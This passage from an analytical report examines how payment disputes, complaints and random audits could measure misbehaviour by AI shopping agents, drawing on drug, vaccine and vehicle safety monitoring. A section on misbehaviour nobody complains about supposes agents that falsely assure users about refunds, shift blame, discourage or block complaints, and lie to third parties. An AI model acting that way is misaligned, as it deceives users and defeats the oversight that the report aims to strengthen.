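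More people could use this excuse if banks began to pay for agents' mistakes. Mattei and van Wezel write that online shoppers with complaints about delivery or quality found it easier to get their money back by claiming fraud.

False complaints that blame an AI agent would distort research more than ordinary false fraud claims, which mostly end up among reports of stolen cards. Complaints that blame the agent would be counted in the category researchers want to study.

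### Copied letters and sudden surges

Complaint numbers can rise even when problems don't. The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% were about credit reporting. It attributes the growth partly to social media influencers, AI tools, and credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries off their credit reports.

For *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, the fraud commentator McKenna (2026) compared all 3.8 million published complaint descriptions. Apart from dates and sums of money, 43% matched at least one other complaint word for word, and the share was 59% among those from 2025. Almost a quarter of all the descriptions were copies or close variants of 204 letters. One complaint was pasted from a template that ended "Sincerely, Add your name here".

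Removing exact copies would not solve the problem. McKenna found 9,617 complaints based on one letter, but 9,345 of them had unique wording, apparently because software had rewritten the letter to avoid detection. Local businesses can also distort geographic comparisons. One ZIP code in Fort Worth, Texas, produced exact copies at 23 times the national rate per resident, and a researcher who took these for independent complaints might conclude that its residents had unusually many problems with their credit reports.

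A copied letter may still describe a real problem, as McKenna acknowledges. The National Consumer Law Center points to a 2012 FTC study that found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers. It also argues that credit repair firms can't explain the volume, because companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorized third parties. But consumers who buy a template for five dollars and file it themselves are not third parties, so that figure wouldn't count them. Both figures can be right, but neither measures how many of the complaints are false.

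Companies' own judgments are not a reliable way to filter out complaints made without cause. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but a single credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. The CFPB does not publish complaints returned for this reason. A collection that let AI companies reject complaints about their own agents would have the same weakness.

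Copied complaints also succeed more often. McKenna found that 46% of complaints based on widely used templates ended in a correction, deletion or other non-monetary relief, compared with 21% of other complaints. Researchers who treat relief as a sign of merit, as Gao and colleagues did for Bank of America, would label many copied complaints justified.

Publicity can set off a surge of complaints within hours. When the CFPB announced action against Block, the owner of Cash App, on 16 January 2025, a template complaint about Cash App appeared the same day, and people filed 9,793 copies the next day. Influencers had been selling such letters with a false promise of automatic payouts. In its annual report, the bureau also notes that complaints about checking accounts spiked after it announced several enforcement cases. News of a shopping agent's failure could have a similar effect. Some of the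 new complaints would come from people who had just learned that the agent was to blame, and others from people who hoped for a refund.

AI has made it easier to write a complaint. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 687,241 complaints to the CFPB and estimated the share of AI-assisted text across many complaints at once instead of judging each one. The method flagged 1.5% of the text from before ChatGPT existed, which is its error rate, and 17.7% of the text from August 2024. The current share is probably higher.

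AI writing tools could help some people complain who would otherwise stay silent. Anderson had found that less educated victims complained less, but Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere). Their data cannot show whether AI led new people to complain or only helped people who would have written anyway. *The New Pro Se* (2026) also finds more signs of AI drafting in federal court complaints from people without lawyers.

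AI-written complaints may be harder to interpret. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae showing that the language of these complaints differs measurably from that of others. A chatbot might add plausible details that the user never mentioned. If many users asked the same chatbot to describe agents' mistakes, their accounts could sound alike even if the mistakes had different causes.

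### Refunds that leave little trace

Some justified complaints never become chargebacks because the issuer or merchant refunds the customer first. Javelin reports that issuers settle small disputes with valued customers as a courtesy, without pursuing the merchant. Processing a dispute costs a US issuer about $9 to $10, so absorbing the price of a cheap item may make sense. Mastercard also sells an alert service that lets merchants refund a purchase before a chargeback begins.

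Many disputes may end without a chargeback, leaving at most the bank's own notes as a record. Americans filed 158 million disputes in 2025, while Datos expected 114.4 million chargebacks in all of North America. If the two figures are comparable, more than a quarter of disputes ended without a chargeback.

Issuers can be generous even when the evidence is against their customer. Eleven institutions told Datos that when a merchant met Visa's Compelling Evidence test, they still refunded the cardholder in an average of 36% of cases. A fifth of the issuers in Javelin's survey did not track how many transactions each customer disputed, so they would struggle to identify customers who repeatedly disputed transactions.

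### Misbehavior that gives nobody a reason to complain

An agent that hides its mistakes will receive fewer complaints than one that admits them. Suppose two agents each buy non-refundable tickets for 1,000 users who asked for refundable ones. One agent admits this, and 45% of its users complain, the same share as among the fraud victims Anderson studied. The other assures its users that the tickets are refundable. If one user in ten later has to cancel and discovers the truth, and 45% of those complain, this agent receives 45 complaints and the honest one 450. The complaint counts would make the honest agent look ten times worse, although both made the same error.

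Concealment can also affect what users do after they find a problem. If an agent tells a user that the airline changed the fare, she might complain to the airline instead. If it tells her that a refund is impossible, she might give up. If she has asked the agent to check her card statements or handle her complaints, it could prevent a report from being made. An agent that has learned to give reassuring answers could do all of this without planning to deceive her.

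This is an argument rather than a finding about shopping agents, but the fraud surveys support part of it. Only 6% of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 43% of those whose purchase never arrived. The surveys may have missed victims who never suspected fraud, so the true complaint rate for hidden fraud is probably even lower.

Small losses can add up to serious harm without attracting much attention. Judging by the average loss, the unnamed company in Raval's study took between about $490 million and $1.1 billion from its 12.3 million victims, but it drew only 4,271 complaints. That is still more than in any of the other eight cases, so a large number of victims can make up for a low reporting rate if the victims can see that something is wrong. Slightly overpriced orders give no such sign, and an extra $2 from each of 12.3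 million people would total about $25 million.

Harm to third parties is even harder to find in these records. For example, a museum that sold a student ticket because an agent falsely claimed its user was a student can't start a chargeback, even if it discovers the lie. The CFPB wouldn't be much help either, because it defines complaints as being about a consumer's personal experience with a financial product or service.

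## What can be inferred about rates of misbehavior from reports alone?

Disputes and complaints alone cannot show how often agents misbehave. Researchers can use them to compare agents, or combine them with other data to estimate a rate, but every method relies on assumptions that the reports cannot confirm.

### An invented million purchases

Suppose agents make 1,000,000 purchases, of which 5,000 depart from the user's instructions. Users notice 2,000 of these and dispute 200. They also dispute 0.2% of the other 995,000 purchases, or 1,990, because of late parcels, stolen cards or second thoughts. Banks receive 2,190 disputes in total. About 9% of them involve misbehavior, and those 200 disputes cover 4% of the purchases in which an agent misbehaved.

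A researcher who counted every dispute as an agent's error would estimate a misbehavior rate of 0.22%, less than half the true rate of 0.5%. One who read every file and correctly identified the 200 real cases would estimate 0.02%, which is even further off. The first estimate is closer only because the false cases partly offset the real ones that were never disputed.

Now suppose the provider releases a new version of the agent, and disputes over misbehavior fall by half. The table shows two possible reasons.

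| | Old version | New version, if users notice half as much | New version, if it misbehaves half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from instructions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Departures that users notice | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disputes over misbehavior | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Other disputes | 1,990 | 1,990 | 1,995 |
| All disputes | 2,190 | 2,090 | 2,095 |

Banks would see almost the same pattern of chargebacks whether an agent had started behaving better or its mistakes had only become harder to spot.

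A count of disputes also means little without a denominator, the number of purchases. If disputes double while purchases triple, the dispute rate has fallen by a third. Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with a reliable denominator, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, so the news was a poor guide to the number of collisions. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of news incidents stayed flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline, though not by a statistically significant amount. To calculate a dispute rate for shopping agents, a researcher would need the number of purchases from providers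 or card networks.

### Comparing one agent with the average

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to compare groups without knowing the true rate for any of them. They check whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the population. They mainly study groups of people but note that a group could also be a batch of medicine. An agent version or a type of purchase would work the same way.

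The method relies on the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. In an invented example with 2,190 reports and 5,000 harmful events, the ratio is 0.44. The ratio also counts unfounded reports, so it can be high even if few of the people harmed report.

Suppose one agent version makes 20% of purchases but accounts for 35% of disputes, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, it must misbehave at least 1.4 times as often as the average (1.75/1.25). Dai and colleagues use the same three numbers in their example. In general, if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least β/b.

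A version's disputes per purchase equal its misbehavior per purchase multiplied by its disputes per case of misbehavior. The same relationship holds when each of these is expressed as a multiple of the average. A version with 35% of the disputes and 20% of the purchases has 1.75 times the average number of disputes per purchase. If its disputes per case of misbehavior are at most 1.25 times the average, its misbehavior per purchase must be at least 1.4 times the average.

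The result is only as reliable as the figure of 1.25, which a researcher has to assume. In the earlier example, two agents each bought 1,000 wrong tickets. The one that admitted its mistakes received 450 complaints, and the one that hid them received 45. The honest agent made half the purchases but received 91% of the complaints, which is 1.82 times its share of purchases. A researcher who assumed a limit of 1.25 would wrongly conclude that it misbehaves at least 1.45 times as often as the average.

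Comparisons between types of purchase have a similar problem because people are more likely to pursue large losses. If airline tickets made up 10% of purchases and 40% of disputes, their share of disputes would be four times their share of purchases. But if users disputed a wrong ticket five times as readily as the average wrong purchase, the method would show only that the relative risk for tickets was at least 0.8, so agents could still be handling tickets better than other purchases.

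Unrelated disputes can also hide a real difference between versions. In the invented example, agents receive 219 disputes per 100,000 purchases. A version that misbehaved twice as often would receive about 238, only 9% more, because most disputes have other causes. A researcher should therefore first narrow the files to disputes that allege a wrong or unauthorized purchase. Even then, comparing versions would miss a fault that they all shared equally.

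Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate an absolute rate if one knows how often people report when they have been harmed and when they haven't. In the invented example these figures are 4% and 0.2%, and users dispute 0.219% of all purchases. The misbehavior rate is then (0.219 − 0.2) / (4 − 0.2), or 0.5%, which is correct. But if the researcher believed that users disputed 0.21% of correct purchases instead of 0.2%, the estimate would fall by about half, to 0.24%. Researchers are unlikely to know this figure to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

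### Raising an alarm as reports arrive

Dai and colleagues turn this comparison into a test that runs continuously as reports come in. In one version, each group has an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group is over-represented by exactly a chosen factor, such as two. If its true over-representation is no higher than that, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $290 is at most one in 290. If the test flags a group when its gambler reaches $290, the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups is at most 10%, no matter how long the test runs.

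Dai and colleagues tried this betting test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex and compared each group's share of reports with its estimated share of vaccinations. With the factor set to two, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. However, the researchers ran the test in hindsight and already knew which side effect to look for.

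Their second trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the data showed how often this happened in each of 115 groups. The team had no complaints to work with, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain about a refusal. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. In the third, those with the weakest finances complained most.

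With the factor set to 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the pattern. The groups it flagged first had a true risk 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. With the factor at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. Alarms came soonest when the people with the weakest finances complained most, and complaints were then the poorest guide to the harm in question. In one such setting, the fastest of the three tests flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal, so a quick alarm may be a sign of bad reporting.

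A card network could run the same test on agent versions, and a few hundred relevant disputes might be enough to detect a large difference. The network would need to know which version made each purchase and what share of purchases each version handled. Those shares change whenever a provider releases an update, but Dai and colleagues say the test can be adapted to this. They also show that if two groups are harmed equally, the test tends to detect the harm to the larger group first, so a rarely used agent could keep making mistakes longer.

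The test's guarantee against false alarms also assumes that reports are independent of each other. A flood of copied letters about an agent, like the one about Cash App, could trigger an alarm while adding very little new information.

### Comparing the mix of disputes

A researcher who has dispute files but doesn't know how many purchases each agent made could borrow a technique from drug safety called disproportionality analysis, which looks for products with an unusual mix of complaints. The counts in this table are also invented.

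| | Disputes alleging a wrong item | Other disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| All other agents | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares shares. Wrong items account for 15% of agent A's disputes (60 of 400) and 5% of the others' (300 of 6,000), so the ratio is 3.0. The reporting odds ratio compares odds, so it is 60/340 divided by 300/5,700, or about 3.4.

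*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. One common rule flags a combination if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Agent A's chi-square value is about 69, so it would easily qualify.

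But agent A may be no more likely than the others to buy the wrong item. Suppose it made 400,000 purchases and the other agents made 2,000,000. Users then dispute a wrong item in 15 of every 100,000 purchases, both for agent A and for the rest. Agent A's ratio is high because its users file fewer disputes about other problems, 85 per 100,000 purchases compared with 285. It might choose shops that deliver on time, for example. The analysis therefore flags agent A even though its users file fewer disputes per purchase overall.

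The ratio can also hide a problem. If a courier strike added 800 disputes about late parcels to agent A's total, the share about wrong items would fall to 60 of 1,200, or 5%, and the ratio would drop to 1.0, even though the agent had made as many mistakes as before.

Both ratios therefore compare mixes of disputes rather than risks. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using them to compare the safety of different drugs, because the reports don't show how many people took each drug and people may report problems with one drug more readily than with another. Studies comparing these ratios with other measures of risk found only weak to moderate correlations. Even so, researchers often present the ratios as if they measured risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of signals from such analyses.

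The technique is still a low-effort way to decide which files to read first. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend following it with a review of the individual reports. For agent A, that would mean reading the 60 disputes over wrong items to see whether they describe the same error and whether each user's instructions support the claim.

### Learning from confirmed cases

Suppose a researcher has the 200 disputes in which logs confirmed that the agent misbehaved, along with basic data on all the other purchases. The confirmed cases are positive examples. The rest are unlabeled, since each could be a correct purchase or an unreported error. Machine learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabeled data, and *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods.

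The simplest methods assume that every case of misbehavior has the same chance of being confirmed. If that chance is 4%, a researcher can divide the share of purchases that are confirmed cases, 0.02%, by 4% to get the true misbehavior rate of 0.5%. Similarly, if a program has learned to predict the probability that a purchase will become a confirmed case, dividing that probability by 4% gives the probability of misbehavior.

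But the researcher doesn't know that only 4% of cases came to light. Confirmed cases would also make up 0.02% of purchases if agents misbehaved in only 0.05% of them and 40% of those cases came to light. From the reports alone, the researcher can't tell whether misbehavior is common but rarely reported or rare but often reported. Some methods get around this by assuming that purchases with misbehavior look clearly different from those without it. That assumption works poorly for payment records, where a refundable $280 ticket and a non-refundable one may look identical.

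It is also unlikely that every error has the same chance of coming to light. Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, that the chance depends only on features in the data, such as the price. If a researcher knew that 1% of $10 errors led to a confirmed dispute, they could count each confirmed $10 case as 100 errors. This would correct for people's reluctance to dispute small sums. It cannot correct for errors that have no chance of being reported, because there are no confirmed cases to weight. A program trained on the 200 cases would learn to recognize noticeable errors but might miss a false assurance that a ticket was refundable.

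*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) estimates only how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. Its method is designed for conditions such as injuries from intimate partner violence, which doctors are thought to diagnose in only about a quarter of cases. The method treats the chance of a diagnosis as the probability that a patient has the condition, given their symptoms, multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose in that patient's group. The data aren't enough to determine either number exactly, but they do show how the probability varies with symptoms. That is enough to compare groups, because the unknown scale cancels out in the ratio of their rates.

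The method assumes that every diagnosis is correct, that every true case within a group has the same chance of being diagnosed, and that the same symptoms imply the same probability of the condition in every group. Treating unreviewed disputes as diagnoses would badly violate the first assumption, because 91% of the unreviewed disputes in the invented example do not involve misbehavior.

The third assumption rules out the most interesting use, which is comparing agent versions. If the groups are two versions and the "symptoms" are the price, the shop and the type of product, the assumption means that both versions are equally likely to get the same kind of purchase wrong, which is what a researcher would want to test. The assumption becomes more plausible if the data include the user's instruction and the final order, but then a reviewer could often spot the error by comparing them.

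Shanmugam and Pierson found that their method underestimates the gap between groups if the same symptoms are a stronger sign of the condition in the group where it is more common, which is a plausible way for the third assumption to fail. The method might therefore help to show that an agent serves some users worse than others, even if it could not show by how much.

### Using two complaint channels

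Capture-recapture comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

For agent errors, the two catches could be disputes at the bank and complaints to the agent's provider. Suppose users in the invented example also complain to the provider about 400 of the errors, and 40 of these are among the 200 disputed at the bank. The bank disputes then include a tenth of the errors reported to the provider. If they also include a tenth of all errors, the total is 2,000 (200 × 400 / 40).

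The true number of errors is 5,000. The method found only the 2,000 that users noticed, because the other 3,000 could not appear in either file.

Even the figure of 2,000 depends on the two channels being independent, so that complaining to the provider makes a user neither more nor less likely to go to the bank. Persistent people may do both. If that raised the overlap to 80 cases, the estimate would fall to 1,000. But users who get a refund from the provider have no reason to go to the bank, and an overlap of only 20 would raise the estimate to 4,000. Counting the overlap would also require matching purchases across two companies' records.

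Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that independence between channels is often hard to achieve. They solve this by replacing one of the channels with a random sample of the whole population, so that whether a person is in the sample doesn't depend on whether anyone reported their case.

The team tested this on 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences that the team could use in its estimate. Specialists also examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had already reported. Of the other 188 patients in the sample, 19, or about 10%, had a recurrence that the reports had missed. Applying this share to all 965 patients without a known recurrence gave about 97.5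 missing cases. Adding the 64 known ones produced an estimate of 161.5 recurrences, with a 95% interval from 130 to 204, which suggests that the hospital reports had captured only about 40% of them.

The random sample alone gave a similar estimate, about 160, but with a wider interval of 113 to 206. Reports from a biased channel can therefore make an estimate more precise when a random sample covers the cases they miss.

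### Checking purchases that nobody disputed

The same design would work for agents. A researcher would review the disputes, then draw a random sample of undisputed purchases and compare each user's instruction with the order and with what the agent told the user. In the invented example, a sample of 10,000 undisputed purchases should contain about 48 errors, which scales up to about 4,800 across all undisputed purchases. Adding the 200 errors from the disputes gives the correct total of 5,000. A sample of this size would give a 95% interval for the total of roughly 3,600 to 6,400.

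Of these methods, only a random audit can estimate misbehavior that nobody noticed. Suppose agents had made only 2,000 errors and users had noticed them all. The bank could still have received 200 disputes and the provider 400 complaints, with 40 cases reported to both. These reports would be the same as when agents made 5,000 errors and users noticed 2,000. But the sample of undisputed purchases should contain about 18 errors in the first case and 48 in the second.

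The audit would also show what share of errors users dispute. If 200 disputes correspond to between 3,600 and 6,400 errors, that share is between about 3% and 6%. A researcher could use this range to estimate errors from later dispute counts without repeating the audit every month, though the range might no longer apply after an update that made errors easier or harder to notice.

An auditor who asks users whether they got what they wanted may prompt them to file disputes. For disease monitoring, *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends choosing the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that the sampling cannot affect who volunteers. For purchases, that would mean waiting about 120 days, until most dispute deadlines had passed. The provider would have to keep the instructions and logs at least that long.

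The sample must also come from a complete list of purchases. If the auditor could examine only the chats of users who agreed to share them, the result would apply only to those users, who may give clearer instructions or have less to hide. Purchases made by agents that pass for human shoppers would probably not be on the list.

Even rare mistakes by reviewers can greatly inflate the estimated rate. If a reviewer wrongly found an error in one of every 200 correct purchases, the sample of 10,000 would produce about 50 false errors on top of the 48 real ones, roughly doubling the estimate. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to records that sometimes misidentify cases, but a researcher would still need to know how often the reviewers were wrong. Having a second reviewer check every alleged error would help, and would not take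 long with only about 100 to check.

Reviewers in the audit can find only what is in the records. A reviewer with the instruction and the order could catch a non-refundable ticket bought against the instruction, but would need the pages the agent read to tell whether it deliberately passed over a cheaper shop.

Audits also tend to miss very rare misbehavior. If agents did something seriously harmful in 10 of the million purchases, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing every case. Finding none would only rule out rates above about 300 in a million, with 95% confidence. A dispute would be much more likely to reveal one of those 10 cases if the user noticed it and lost enough money to be angry.

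## What do medicine, vehicles and aviation show about using such reports?

Nobody appears to have audited a random sample of agents' purchases, so researchers would have to start with incomplete reports. Regulators of medicines, vehicles and aircraft have worked with such reports for decades, and their experience suggests what disputes and complaints could reveal about agents.

### Reports about drugs and vaccines

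For many years the main US database of drug side effects was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients can choose whether to report a suspected side effect, but manufacturers must report any they hear of, according to the FDA. Manufacturers expedite reports that involve both a serious outcome and an effect the drug's label doesn't mention, according to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*. Each event gets a code from a standard medical vocabulary, and FDA staff look for drugs with an unusual mix of codes.

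The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run a separate system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), since 1990. Anyone can file a report without showing that the vaccine caused the problem. James Laidler, an American doctor, tested this by reporting that a flu shot had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. VAERS accepted the report, and staff removed it only after phoning him and getting his permission.

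In March 2026 the FDA moved FAERS into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays VAERS reports. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, and it now publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, says it is unclear how anyone will verify claims at that speed. The FDA cautions that the reports are unverified and can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*.

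Reports become much more useful once specialists review them. By 10 January 2021, VAERS had received 1,266 reports after about 4 million first doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Reviewers identified 108 possible severe allergic reactions and confirmed 10 as anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind. Eight days later they had confirmed 19 cases, or 2.5 per million doses, compared with 4.7 per million for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, according to *Reports of Anaphylaxis After Receipt of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in the US*, a summary by the British pharmacy service SPS.

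These reviewers could request medical records, knew how many doses doctors had given and had a written definition of anaphylaxis, whereas banks have no written definition of an agent's error.

### How many side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many of them appeared in the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% did not. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. One Canadian study, described in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, found that only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction had reached the national monitoring program.

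The unreported share varies widely, so researchers can't correct for it by always multiplying the reports by about 17, the factor that a 94% share would imply. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared FAERS reports with the number of side effects expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the reported share ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs, reports outnumbered expected events, perhaps because of duplicate reports or because the expected number was too low.

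Reporting rates can differ widely even for the same reaction. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller et al., 2020) compared VAERS reports with rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the medical records of several large health care organizations. VAERS received reports of about 13% of anaphylaxis cases after ordinary flu vaccines, but 76% after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Health officials had asked doctors to watch the swine flu vaccine closely, which may explain the difference.

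Whether doctors report also depends on what they know and believe about reporting, according to an earlier review that *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan from the US health department that includes reimbursements for doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects. The payments might reduce underreporting, but a rise in reports after they begin would reveal little about the vaccines. Jake Scott, a physician, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the plan will produce worse evidence.

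### A vaccine withdrawn after 15 reports

VAERS had its best-known success with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference could have been due to chance.

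By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after roughly 1.5 million doses. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 vaccinated infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only about a dozen of the reported cases began that soon, so a simple comparison showed no more cases than expected.

But the CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination, whereas coincidental cases should have been spread over the following weeks. The CDC recommended a pause on 16 July and began studies with proper comparison groups, which confirmed the link. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that 47% of intussusception cases after rotavirus vaccination were reported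 to VAERS.

Timing could give similar evidence about agents. If complaints about duplicate orders clustered in the three days after an update, an investigator would have reason to examine the update even without knowing the true error rate. Fifteen reports were enough in the RotaShield case partly because intussusception is rare and unmistakable. Complaints about unwanted purchases are common, so fifteen would be hard to notice among thousands of others.

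### Myocarditis and the misuse of death counts

VAERS also helped show that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, mainly in young men. Israeli officials raised the concern in spring 2021, and the FDA added a warning in late June. Dai and colleagues' betting test would have flagged the risk in young men three months before that warning.

CDC researchers later reviewed 1,991 reports from the first eight months of vaccination and found that 1,626 met their definition of myocarditis. For boys aged 16 and 17, they calculated about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, far above the usual rate. They could calculate this rate because they knew how many doses each age group had received. From the reports alone, which like a dispute file don't include such totals, they could have learned only that most of the patients were young men.

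Other people used VAERS without a denominator or any review. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. The number came from VAERS, but emergency rules required vaccine providers to report a death after vaccination even if they saw no connection. Over 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by then. Nearly 0.9% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so among 100 million people chosen at random, around 17,000 would die each week. Thousands of death reports would be unsurprising even if the vaccines had killed nobody.

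The count didn't prove that the vaccines were safe either, since some deaths go unreported. To test their safety, researchers had to compare death rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people of similar age and health. People would be likely to misread a public count of disputes in the same way, especially for the most popular agent.

### Heart attacks that nobody blamed on a painkiller

Reports are poor at revealing that a product makes a common problem slightly more common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A team that included the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

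FAERS had not made this clear. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack will think of smoking or cholesterol before a painkiller. Underreporting was not the only failure, because an earlier trial had shown signs of the risk in 2000. But the harm becomes visible only when someone compares many people with a suitable control group, and the same is true of the harm from an agent that regularly picks a slightly more expensive shop.

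Graham's team had made such a comparison using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care organization and insurer. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a national system that could do the same for other drugs.

### Sentinel: searching insurance claims

The result was Sentinel, which the FDA piloted from 2009 and launched in full in 2016. It mainly uses claims that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies submit to insurers to get paid. Insurers and health systems keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. To check a drug, the FDA sends each of them the same program. The program might find everyone who started the drug, follow them until a claim contains the code for a heart attack, and do the same for people on a comparable drug. The insurers and health systems return mostly totals instead of patients' files.

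Sentinel's search of insurance claims is the closest medical equivalent to a search of payment records. Both kinds of record exist to process payments, and neither requires a patient or shopper to suspect that a product caused harm. Insurers also know who was enrolled and for how long, which gives Sentinel the denominator that FAERS lacks.

The blood thinner dabigatran drew more reports of harm than warfarin, a much older blood thinner, but had lower rates of bleeding in insurance claims. After approving dabigatran in 2010, the FDA received many reports of patients bleeding, sometimes fatally. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit, counted 3,781 US reports of serious harm from dabigatran in 2011 and 1,106 from warfarin. The FDA then searched insurance claims through the Sentinel pilot. It found 1.6 hospitalizations for stomach or intestinal bleeding per 100,000 days of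 dabigatran use, compared with 3.5 for warfarin. For bleeding in the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4.

Doctors had probably reported bleeding on dabigatran more readily because the drug was new, while they already knew that warfarin caused bleeding. But the claims analysis made little adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older Medicare patients matched the groups more carefully and found that dabigatran caused about 28% more major stomach and intestinal bleeding than warfarin, but about two thirds less bleeding in the skull. Comparing rates instead of counts doesn't help much if the groups are too different. Similarly, an AI agent used mainly to book flights will have different disputes from one used mainly to buy groceries.

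Researchers also used Sentinel to study RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine. A trial with nearly 70,000 infants had found no increase in intussusception. Researchers examined claims covering more than 500,000 first doses, confirmed the cases with medical records, and estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received a first dose. That was roughly a seventh of the risk from RotaShield, and doctors continued to use RotaTeq because its benefits were much larger than the risk.

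### How often are billing codes correct?

A hospital chooses a billing code to get paid, so the code may not describe the patient accurately. To check, Sentinel researchers obtained the medical charts of patients with a particular code and asked specialists whether the patients had the condition. The share of patients with the code whose condition was confirmed is called the positive predictive value.

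Specialists confirmed 86% of the heart attack cases they could assess, 77 of 122 anaphylaxis cases (63%), and only about a quarter of the cases of severe liver injury in patients with no earlier liver disease. Heart attacks have fairly definite tests and usually lead straight to a hospital, while several of the liver codes also cover milder conditions. Researchers could therefore use the heart attack codes almost unchanged, but had to read charts before counting liver injuries.

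In the invented example of a million purchases, the positive predictive value of a dispute was about 9%, well below even that of the liver codes. Restricting the search to "not as described" disputes over purchases marked as made by an agent should raise it, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, someone would have to follow the Sentinel teams' method by taking a few hundred disputes under one code and comparing each user's instruction with the order.

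This check finds false alarms but not missed cases, because the Sentinel teams started from coded cases. A code could be right every time specialists looked and still be missing from the records of most patients who had the condition.

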